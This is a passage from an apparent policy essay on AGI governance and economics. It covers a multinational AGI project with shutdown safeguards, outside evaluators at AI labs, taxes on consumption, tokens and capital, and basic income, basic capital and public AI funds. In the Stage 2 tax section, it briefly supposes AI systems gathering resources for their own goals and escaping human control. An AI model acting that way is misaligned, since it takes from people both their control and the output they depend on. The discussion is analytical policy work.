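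The draft also tries to stop the strongest member from leaving and taking the technology with it. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States, and the model would be encrypted so that no country could use it without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These safeguards matter because the treaty postpones the permanent arrangements until up to five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 if that comes sooner. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat when satellites were profitable and useful, but it might be much less willing to give up a majority in a project that had made most human labour unnecessary.

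The ban on outside training would remove competing laboratories, which are one of the best protections against a takeover. Forethought lists concentration of power among the costs of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies, and calls its support for the idea tentative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to keep the companies. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI under government rules, with stronger corporate governance and shareholders from many countries. This would be easier to start than a joint project because companies and stock markets already exist. However, foreign shareholders would have less protection than foreign governments with a shutdown switch, and the plan depends on reducing the risk that a state that wanted the technology would seize it.

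AI companies can give outside assessors inside access without a treaty. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November METR used its access to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. OpenAI has since made agreements with four assessors, but it can delay their publications.

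These assessors mostly study what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. To guard against a coup, someone would also have to check who inside the company or the government was using the most capable models, and for what. The assessors get access by agreement with the companies, so an executive or a president planning to misuse a model could try to end that agreement first. A law that guaranteed access would be harder to cancel quietly, and if the assessors reported to a legislature as well as to the company, their sudden removal would alert legislators to possible misuse.

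## How could governments raise revenue when wages are a small share of income?

Most governments get much of their revenue from taxes on people's work. When wages make up 60% of national income, a 30% tax on all wages raises 18% of national income. If automation cuts wages to 5% of national income, the same tax raises 1.5%.

Revenue in dollars need not fall. If the economy had grown 12-fold, 1.5% of it would equal 18% of the original economy. But public services tend to cost more as incomes rise, and many more people would need support, so a government with flat revenue would soon struggle to cover its costs.

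### Why governments tax work

Korinek and Lockwood begin with what most tax economists recommend for today's economy. Governments should raise most of their money from taxes on earnings and a broad consumption tax with about the same rate on most goods. They should also tax pollution, land and economic rents, but not the normal return on capital.

A tax on the normal return penalises people who wait to spend their money. Suppose someone has $70 left after income tax and can spend it now or save it for 30 years at 5%. Saving turns it into about $302. If the government also takes 30% of the interest each year, the saver ends up with about $197. The tax cuts what the saver can buy by 35% but takes nothing from someone who spends the money at once. People therefore save less, and firms have fewer machines for their workers to use.

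Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under fairly broad conditions, a government can redistribute more efficiently by raising taxes on high earnings than by taxing capital income. Some economists, such as Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, still recommend taxing capital income, including the normal return.

In principle, a government can tax rents alone by acting as a silent partner in every firm. For example, it could pay 30% of the cost of each investment and later take 30% of the proceeds. If an investment earns only the normal return, the government gets its money back with interest, so all its net revenue comes from rents. But it would have to share losses as readily as gains, which is hard to arrange in practice.

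### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Raising the tax on wages would not help much. At the rate that raises the most money, its revenue as a share of output is

*s* / (1 + ε*s*),

where *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, this comes to 46% of output when the labour share is 0.6, but less than 5% when the labour share is 0.05, even with a tax rate of nearly 98%.

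The main tax in Stage 1 would be on consumption. With a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. This is equivalent to a 20% wage tax for a worker who spends everything, and to a one-time 20% tax on the fortune of an heir with $1 million. Waiting doesn't reduce the heir's burden. If the fortune doubles before it is spent, it buys $1.6 million worth of goods instead of $800,000, so the tax doesn't reduce the return on saving.

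A consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. As wages shrink, a growing share of the tax falls on existing wealth, and owners cannot go back and accumulate less of it. In a model with no wages at all, the government can keep raising the rate without discouraging work or saving. Suppose one person owns everything in an economy that produces 100 units of goods, a second person owns nothing, and the government splits the revenue equally between them.

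| Consumption tax | The owner consumes | The other person consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 10 |
| 100% | 75 | 25 |
| 900% | 55 | 45 |

Nobody expects a 900% tax to work in practice. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all the taxes that Americans pay today. At much higher rates, people would have strong reasons to evade the tax or to do things themselves instead of buying goods and services. For example, someone might wash dishes by hand because the government taxes dishwashers but not time at the sink. The damage grows roughly with the square of the rate, so tripling a tax does about nine times as much damage. Korinek and Lockwood think it might be worth taxing goods differently at such high rates, with higher taxes on those used in time-consuming activities. A modest tax on the normal return to capital could also help once consumption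 taxes reached their practical limit.

A government could instead tax existing wealth directly, once. Economists are wary of this because owners who have seen one such tax will expect another and invest less. Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, has this problem. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), it would also apply to any company whose AI sales later reached $200 million a year, so future founders would expect to be taxed too.

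A sudden rise in the consumption tax also falls on existing wealth, including the savings of pensioners who paid income tax when they earned the money. If rich people expected a later government to lower the rate, they could put off spending until then. The tax avoids distorting decisions about saving only if people believe the rate will stay the same.

### Tokens, chips, robots and land

Many politicians would rather tax AI itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate. Progressives in Congress have proposed taxes on the energy that data centres use and on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). One bill would tax tokens and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov,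 *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

Korinek and Lockwood sort these proposals by whether they tax what people consume or what firms use to produce it.

| Tax | What it falls on | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, digital services and robot services sold to households | Consumption | Stage 1 |
| Compute and robots | Capital that firms can build more of | Mainly Stage 2 |
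| Land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits | Things in fixed supply | Both stages |
| Monopoly profits | Economic rent | Both stages |

The distinction matters because a tax on production can lead firms to make things wastefully. Suppose a firm can do a job with AI for $100 or with other equipment for $105. A 10% tax on the AI raises its price to $110, so the firm switches to the other equipment. Society uses an extra $5 of resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

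One good reason to make exceptions is harm to other people. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren wants to tax data centres according to the energy they use, partly because they push up household electricity bills. Economists generally support charging companies for costs they impose on others, even if the tax also discourages some investment. The other good reason is to steer invention. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a tax on robots could encourage firms to develop tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, though this works only while labour is still worth something.

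Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed case for a token tax in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They would add a percentage to the price of AI use, such as 10 cents on each dollar, and collect it in the country where the customer is. A country without AI companies could then raise revenue from AI, and companies could not avoid the tax by moving their data centres. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt use by businesses.

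AI companies would have an incentive to under-report tokens, so Irwin and colleagues propose audits in three steps. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. The first two steps depend on technical problems that nobody has solved, so only the most intrusive step is available for now. Firms that run open models on their own machines could escape the tax altogether.

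Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation. If a company learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, a tax on computation raises half as much, while a token tax raises the same amount. But this is true only if the token tax is a fixed charge per token, and they propose a percentage of the price. The price of AI is falling so quickly that revenue from a percentage tax would fall too unless people bought far more tokens.

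The exemption for businesses is sensible, but it undermines much of the political case for the tax. Companies replace workers by using AI at work, which the tax would exempt. The tax would then be close to an ordinary sales tax on chatbot subscriptions, which a country with a value-added tax (VAT) can already collect.

Taxes on land and natural resources are harder to avoid, since nobody can move land abroad or stop producing it. But they can raise only limited revenue, because Trammell and Patel put the natural-resource share of income at no more than about 5%. Taxing away more than all of that income would make the land worthless to own, though cities could raise somewhat more from valuable urban land.

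### Harvesting an economy that runs on AI

In Stage 2, even a consumption tax would miss most of the economy, because AI systems would use much of their output for purposes other than human consumption. This could happen if a few owners became so rich that they had nothing left to buy and reinvested almost everything, or if AI systems accumulated resources for goals of their own. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood see a tax on AI capital as the main way for people to get a share of the output.

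They treat the AI economy like a forest. If people cut down too much this year, there will be less wood in future, and if they cut down too little, they go without for no good reason. In the simple version of the model, people live entirely on the tax, and the government chooses a constant rate to make their lifetimes as good as possible. The best rate is

τ = 1 − β,

where β is how much people value well-being next year relative to well-being now. If β is 0.96, meaning that people discount the future by about 4% a year, the government should take 4% of AI capital each year.

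Suppose there are 100 units of AI capital, which would grow by 10% a year without a tax. After one year there are 110. A 4% tax takes 4.4 units and leaves 105.6, so the capital grows by 5.6% a year. People receive the following amounts at different tax rates.

| Yearly tax | Growth of AI capital | Year 1 | Year 25 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 2.2 | 13.3 | 87.2 |
| 4% | 5.6% | 4.4 | 16.3 | 63.5 |
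| 8% | 1.2% | 8.8 | 11.7 | 15.8 |

Raising the rate slightly, from 4% to 4.1%, shows why 4% is best. The payment from a given amount of capital rises by 2.5%, but the capital then grows about 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year. With β at 0.96, the average payment, weighted by how much people value it now, is 24 years away. By then, slower growth has reduced the payment by about 2.5%, which cancels the gain. An increase is therefore worthwhile only when the rate is below 4%.

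The growth rate does not appear in the formula because the model assumes that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are. If a 1% rise mattered less as people got richer, they would want more consumption sooner. In one such case, Korinek and Lockwood get a tax rate of about 11% when capital grows at 20% a year before tax, and between 6% and 7% when it grows at 10%. The model also assumes that the tax does not affect how much the AI spends on its own goals, an assumption nobody can check.

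In the example, a 4% tax on the whole stock of capital takes 4.4 of the 10 units of income, equivalent to a 44% income tax. Governments could base such a tax on corporation tax, which already applies to entities that aren't people. They would have to remove the deductions for interest and depreciation, which now exempt much of the normal return.

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School thinks much of this is less radical than it looks. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most rich countries already have a VAT, and that governments everywhere tax dividends, capital gains and profits despite what the theory recommends. He suggests they do so partly because taxing capital owners makes the whole system seem legitimate to everyone else. If AI made goods abundant, discouraging some investment would matter even less. He is more worried about people losing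 their careers, and would consider paying them to do meaningful work.

His sharpest question is why, in Stage 2, AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood have no answer, and the harvesting tax makes sense only where people can still enforce it. The result is still useful where a few very rich owners reinvest nearly everything, or where a non-profit runs the AI for people's benefit. By the same logic, the non-profit would pay out about 4% of its resources each year and reinvest the rest.

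### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want a tax on capital much sooner. Their essay calls a global, highly progressive one "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell conceded that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, could spread income without discouraging saving. But it would not stop a few people from eventually owning nearly all the capital. To keep power widely shared as well, a tax has to take a larger share of larger fortunes. Trammell and Patel would start with large inheritances. They cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing it should discourage saving less.

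The tax would have to be global because capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor can move capital out without shipping any machines, by no longer replacing or adding to those in the high-tax country. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the income into the low-tax country, it takes about eight years for that country to have twice as much as the other. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year. Computer chips also wear out or become outdated quickly. At 30% a year, the depreciation rate Trammell and Patel cite for AI processors, chips that aren't replaced lose half their value in about two years.

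Today a factory needs workers, and a small tax haven has few. Once robots could staff the factory, an investor could build it almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. Other countries can pressure tax havens now because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report American account holders. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

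### Would workers end up paying?

Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that even a perfectly enforced global tax on capital income might hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose capital gets a third of income and savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes 20% of capital income, investments have to earn 6.25% before tax, and people stop funding any that earn less. In a textbook economy with no depreciation and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) of 1, the capital stock ends up about 28% smaller and wages about 11% lower. Workers lose about 7% of the original national income while the tax raises only about 6% of it, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

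If savers instead kept the same amount of capital whatever it earned, the tax would have no effect on wages, and owners would earn 4% instead of 5%. The outcome depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which savers change how much capital they provide when the after-tax return changes by 1%. This differs from σ, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel need elastic supply for capital to accumulate explosively but inelastic supply for their tax to work. A high σ increases the loss of capital, because firms cut back further when capital becomes more expensive.

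During the transition, taxing capital becomes riskier for workers as capital's share of income rises. If technology stays the same, each 1% rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by 0.5% when capital gets a third of income and by 4% when it gets 80% (capital's share divided by labour's). This no longer holds if machines can fully replace people. In Restrepo's model, where they can, wages don't depend on the amount of compute, so a tax that slowed the building of data centres would slow economic growth without cutting today's wages.

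Albrecht also doubts that labour's share will fall to nearly zero. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete, so an AI chip might lose 30% of its value each year, and savers might want a 3% return on top of that. To keep growing without limit, capital would have to earn at least 33% a year, however much of it there was. Otherwise, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%, and a 30% tax on wages would still raise 6% to 9% of national income.

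Nobody knows how elastic the supply of capital would be after AGI. Supply would probably be very elastic for a country acting alone, since investors could go elsewhere. With global coordination, much would depend on why the richest people save. Someone saving for retirement might save less if returns fell. Someone accumulating wealth for influence, as Trammell expects some people to do, might keep saving anyway, and the tax would then fall mostly on the owner. Albrecht's argument is a good reason to prefer a consumption tax if the only aim is to share income, but a weaker reason if the aim is to keep ownership and power widely spread, because a consumption tax doesn't do that.

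### The American budget over the next 30 years

Most governments will face a milder version of the problem first. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how four scenarios would affect US federal debt if tax and spending rules stayed roughly as they are. The debt is about 101% of GDP now, and official projections put it at 175% in 30 years.

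| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with 175% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs go, and new ones appear | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | About 49 points lower |
| Capital wins, with 6% fewer workers | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

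The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the two before it but improves the budget no more. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15% of the new capital income, compared with 25.9% of all the richest fifth's income. They start from a rate of about 10% on new investments that earn the normal return and 28% on other capital income, then allow for some evasion. If the extra income in the last scenario went to the richest fifth as both wages and capital income, debt would be 94 points lower. Under today's tax system, a shift of income from labour to capital therefore reduces revenue long before wages disappear.

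Growth may help the budget less than these figures imply. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. Voters have usually insisted that most public spending keep up with the economy, and they might insist harder if AI were making other people rich. The scenarios also don't come close to Stage 1.

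Dynan and colleagues describe several ways to tax capital more without inventing a new tax. They cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who estimates that existing taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of the top 0.1%, where economic income includes gains on unsold assets. He would raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate, and end the rule that exempts an asset's past gains from income tax when its owner dies. A wealth tax would reach more, but the courts might strike down a federal one. All of these changes would discourage some investment, and would discourage more if other countries kept their rates low.

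A consumption tax has the practical advantage that Congress could wait to see how far AI goes before enacting it. Congress could still tax investors' extraordinary gains after they were made, as long as most of the money remained unspent. Most of it probably would, since the richest owners spend only a small part of what they gain each year.

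## Should people receive cash, services, shares or a public fund?

Once a government has found something to tax, it could send people cash, provide free services, hand out shares or build up a public investment fund. Trammell and Ho compare these options assuming that each gets the same percentage of national income. People could then be about equally well off under any of them at first. The main difference would be how much control people had over the machines and companies that produce the income.

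### How much control comes with the money?

Trammell and Ho put the proposals on a scale from no control to strong control. The last column of the table adds the most obvious way each could fail.

| Proposal | What unhappy citizens could do | What could end the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy by the owners of AI | Very little | The owners change their minds |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Vote for politicians who will tax and regulate the owners | A new government cuts the payment, or the companies move away |
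| Sovereign wealth fund | Elect a government that uses its votes as a shareholder | A government spends the fund on something else |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Vote their own shares | A law cancels the shares |
| UBC with kill switches | Turn off machines that they own | The owners replace the machines |

If a robot maker whose taxes fund part of a basic income moves to a country that doesn't tax it, the basic income shrinks. A public fund that owned 10% of the company would still receive 10% of its dividends and could still vote at its shareholder meetings. Under basic capital, citizens would hold the shares themselves, so a government that wanted the dividends would have to take property from millions of people.

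Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control has more than one dimension. A public fund that voted 20% of a company's shares as a block might get its way more often than millions of citizens with a few shares each. The type of share also affects control. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes through a special class of stock. The company's ordinary voting shares usually trade within about 1% of the price of its non-voting shares, so investors evidently think a small shareholder's vote is worth almost nothing. Basic capital in such a company would give citizens dividends but hardly any control.

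Trammell and Ho include kill switches to show how far the principle could go, and they warn that doing it badly would carry immense risks. Each citizen would own some equipment outright, with a device that could redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. As with a strike, this would work only if many people acted together, because a company with a million robots would barely notice losing one. New machines would need switches too. At the 30% annual depreciation rate that Trammell and Patel use for AI processors, today's chips would keep only about 3% of their value after ten years, so if owners could install new machines without switches, citizens would lose nearly all their leverage within a decade.

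Universal basic services are hard to place on the scale because they concern what people consume, not who controls production. The government would provide all basic needs for free, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states leave mostly to the market. Few people propose limiting transfers after AGI to a list of necessities. The case for services is stronger if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If rents tripled, a family that gets $3,000 a month and pays $1,200 in rent would owe $3,600, more than its whole income, while a family with a guaranteed home would be safe. But a government that houses its critics can threaten to evict them, so services can leave people with even less independence than cash does.

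### Why not just send cash?

People who received a basic income could use it to buy control, through bonds, voting shares or, as Trammell and Ho suggest, a family farm. They could also spend it all and trust that the next payment would come. Someone with a sick child may need money now much more than a vote at a chip maker's annual meeting. People generally know what they need better than the government does, which is also why economists usually prefer cash to food stamps.

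Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out control anyway. People might save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to always being able to earn a living. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few rich owners with armies of drones. Finally, a government might provide control more cheaply than individuals could buy it. A large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot get into, and it can vote on behalf of people who would not study the companies themselves.

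The argument about protecting everyone is the most persuasive, because it holds even if people make no mistakes. Suppose a buyer offers each of 260 million adults $50 for the votes attached to their shares. One person's votes will almost never decide anything, so a sensible person takes the money. If everyone does, the buyer gets control of much of the economy for $13 billion. People could each choose to sell their votes even if they would all prefer to keep control together, just as people who all want clean air may each choose to drive.

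The argument about savings is weaker. A government that doubted people's ability to invest would also have to doubt their ability to vote their shares wisely, so the argument supports a professionally run public fund rather than individual shares. The argument about costs also favours a fund, but a fund would leave citizens dependent on the people who run it.

### Which options would last?

Growiec and colleagues compare how policies would affect inequality once AI can do all essential work. In their framework, nearly all income at that point goes to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots, so a policy can have a lasting effect on inequality only if it changes who receives that income.

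| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build compute and robots, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy, land or consumption, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Tax on tokens, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

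The permits come from a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, countries agree to cap how many robots and chips the world builds, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before building anything, which would make it harder to hide the money afterwards.

In the framework, token taxes come last because software's share of income falls towards zero. That result would change if a company kept a model nobody could match.

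Basic capital and a capital tax can produce the same incomes. Suppose capital earns $100, of which one person gets $90 and another gets $10. If the government takes half of this income and splits it equally, they end up with $70 and $30. If it takes half of the shares and splits those equally, the dividends also come to $70 and $30. But the tax is easier to undo. If the rich person persuades parliament to cut the rate to 20%, the incomes become $82 and $18. Undoing the share transfer would mean confiscating shares. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to evade the tax and to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits, although they describe this as speculation.

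A basic income also needs a rule that raises it as the economy grows. In a country where the average income is $90,000, a payment of $12,000 is 13% of the average. If the economy grows by 10% a year and the payment rises only with prices, that share falls to about 1% in 25 years. Shares avoid this problem because their dividends grow with the capital behind them. A government could get the same result by tying a basic income to total capital income, but it would have to defend the rule every year, and Alaska's legislators have ignored their dividend formula since 2016.

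Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, or ownership would soon be concentrated again. Russia tried something similar without that restriction in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring, and many people sold their vouchers for cash. Within a few years a small group controlled much of Russian industry, though rigged auctions later in the decade caused a lot of that concentration.

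A ban on sales would prevent people from raising money on their shares in an emergency, such as losing their home. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, and Amazon never has, so a citizen could own valuable stock and receive no income from it. The government could let people sell a small fraction each year, or hold the shares in a fund that sells some and pays out the cash. Either would make basic capital more useful, but also more like a public fund or a basic income.

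Policies can be judged on more than their effect on inequality. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies on agency, welfare, durability and feasibility. Agency covers whether people keep democratic power, and durability covers whether a policy would still work if AI developed differently from what its designers expected. These criteria often conflict. Cash is the most feasible option, since the US government sent out nearly 160 million payments within about ten weeks in the spring of 2020, but it gives people little agency. Basic capital gives them more agency, but no country has run such a scheme for long. Growiec and colleagues report that no country has permanently adopted a basic income either, though pilots have generally found small effects on how much people work and improvements in their wellbeing.

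### A panel of AI judges

Google DeepMind researchers rated a longer list of 24 policies in a related paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*. They considered outcomes ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour, and recommended a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy.

A negative income tax pays people less as they earn more. If the guarantee is $15,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $10,000, and someone who earns $30,000 or more receives nothing. If jobs disappeared, more people would receive the full amount without any new law, until the scheme had in effect become a basic income. Paying the full guarantee to all 260 million American adults would cost $3.9 trillion a year, about an eighth of today's GDP.

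Such a policy is attractive when nobody knows how far AI will go because it can limit regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. In an invented example with scores out of ten, unemployment insurance gets 9 if job losses are mild and 1 if nearly all paid work disappears. Basic capital gets 4 and 9 in those scenarios, and a negative income tax gets 8 and 6. The worst regret is 8 for unemployment insurance, 5 for basic capital and 3 for the negative income tax, so the negative income tax is the least-regret choice even though it is best in neither scenario. Different scores could produce another winner.

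The DeepMind researchers had several AI agents rate the policies. In this kind of evaluation, researchers typically give the agents different roles or instructions, have them score each option and combine the results. This is quick and cheap, and the agents can apply the same criteria to dozens of policies. A panel of human experts would find it hard to be as consistent across 24 policies and several scenarios.

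The weakness is that several agents may provide little more information than one. If ten judges each make errors of about 2 points, their average is off by about 0.6 when the errors are independent, but by about 1.8 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. AI agents may share many errors because they have learned from much of the same writing, nearly all of it about economies that need workers. There is also no post-AGI economy to check their scores against. Their ratings are best read as a systematic summary of what economists already think. They would be more convincing if different AI models and a panel of human economists produced the same ranking.

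It is easy to check how a negative income tax adjusts to job losses, so the case for it does not depend on the agents. But it does not change who owns capital, and on Trammell and Ho's scale it gives people no more control than a basic income does. A government could use it during the transition, while the extent of automation is still uncertain, and build up a fund or distribute shares at the same time.

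Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes starting with expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular industries and relief for basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the company would consider basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity, but it says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

### Promising the profits in advance

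AI companies could also voluntarily commit in advance to sharing their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that amount to a noticeable fraction of the world economy. Under its illustrative schedule, a developer would give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

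If gross world product is $120 trillion, payments would start once a company's annual profit reached $120 billion, roughly what the most profitable companies earn now. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion. That would be a huge sum for a charity, but only about $21 for each person in the world.

The clause is appealing because companies would sign it before anyone knows who will win. A company that thinks it has a 1% chance of such profits gives up very little by signing, and it may gain goodwill with employees and the public. But it would have to pay only after becoming one of the most powerful organisations in the world, when it could afford the best lawyers and had the most to gain from breaking its promise. It could also reinvest everything so that it reported little profit, or move its earnings to a company that had never signed. The billions of people meant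 to benefit would have no contract to enforce.

OpenAI made such a promise and later dropped it. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, negotiated conditions on the public's behalf. Even so, the promise lasted only six years and ended long before any investor had reached the cap.

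Anthropic has gone further by committing shares now. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, plus 2% more for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate to non-profits or pay money directly to groups such as workers who lose their jobs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that about 20% of the company's shares would go to public purposes, counting the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

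Like the windfall clause, the fund would receive a larger share as the company grew, but Anthropic had not announced the details that determine how much larger. If the company's value rose tenfold and each 50% step were measured from the previous one, it would pass five steps and the fund would reach 15%. If each step were measured from the original baseline, it would pass 18 steps and the fund would reach 41%. The additions are also at the board's discretion, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Shares set aside today are harder to take back than a promise about future profits, but citizens would have no say in how the fund used them, so it counts as philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale. An independent trust with a legal duty to pay would give people a stronger claim.

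Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day he pledged a share in SpaceX to every child in the United States, according to Diario Panorama's *Los trabajadores humanos perderán más que su salario*. If the children kept their shares, this would be a small-scale form of basic capital.

### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Public ownership has supporters who rarely agree. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his 50% stock tax on large AI companies, and President Trump has been open to taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A Verasight poll of 1,690 adults found 69% in favour of the idea, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way, but support for a new benefit often falls once opponents explain who would pay for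 it.

These supporters want different things. A 50% stake could give the public control of a company, while the 5% that OpenAI has discussed offering would leave its managers in charge. The shares the Trump administration already holds belong to the government and do not entitle citizens to a payment.

The payments would be small at first. Half of OpenAI, at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking, would be worth $700 billion, or about $2,060 for each American. A fund that paid out 4% of that a year would give each person about $82. If the company became 50 times as valuable, the annual payment would be about $4,100. A stake in one laboratory would still not replace wages, so a fund meant to support people would have to own a large part of the economy.

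A government that owns AI companies would also lose money by regulating them. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $20 billion, a fund with half the shares would lose $10 billion, and every voter's payment would be a little smaller. Norway mostly avoids this conflict of interest because its fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. An American fund could hold non-voting shares or leave decisions to independent managers, but it would give up much of the control that was supposed to make it better than a basic income.

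Another objection is that the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to create a fund, whereas Norway and Alaska saved oil revenue. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and the fund earned 7%, the government would gain $25 billion a year, or about $74 per person. If share prices fell by 40%, the fund would lose $400 billion and the government would still owe the full $1 trillion. Taxing companies in stock, as Sanders proposes, avoids the borrowing but makes investors wary of future taxes.

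A fund that held only AI companies would lose value in an AI crash, just when people's pension savings were falling too. But the shares could also work as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood favour spreading AI equity widely partly because nobody knows how far AI will go, and the shares would be worth most if AI replaced workers, which is when people would need them. Someone who still had a good job after an AI crash could afford to lose the dividend.

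There is a case for a public fund that owns the industries that would collect the income if wages fell, and these may not be the AI laboratories. If Growiec and colleagues are right about hardware, a fund of laboratory shares could miss most of the income. A broad fund that included chip makers, data centres and the companies that use AI would be safer, but it would cost far more than a stake in two or three famous firms, and no company could donate it.

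### What income cannot replace

In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019), the economist Betsey Stevenson separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a society can find a fair and stable way to share income, and whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time without jobs. Every policy above addresses the first, and a generous one could solve it while leaving many people miserable.

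The social psychologist Marie Jahoda identified five benefits of employment besides pay, which Diario Panorama summarises as structure to the day, contact with other people, a sense of collective purpose, status, and a push to be active. People who can afford to stop working often don't. Bengt Furåker and Anna Davidsson of the University of Gothenburg found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were more likely to take unpaid leave and work shorter hours, but only a small proportion stopped working altogether.

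Lottery winners can choose whether to work, and they live among people who still do. Unemployment is a much worse experience, and a German study suggests that this is partly because of status. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that people who had jobs until they retired were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. People who had been unemployed for a long time became markedly more satisfied when they retired, although their days hardly changed. The researchers think this is because retirement moved them from a group that society looks down on to one that it respects.

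If that is right, how a government presents a payment could matter as well as its size. A benefit only for people who have lost their jobs marks them as failures, which a dividend for everyone avoids. This favours universal payments over a negative income tax, which goes only to people with low earnings. Being out of work might also cause less shame than it does today if little paid work existed, since it would be normal.

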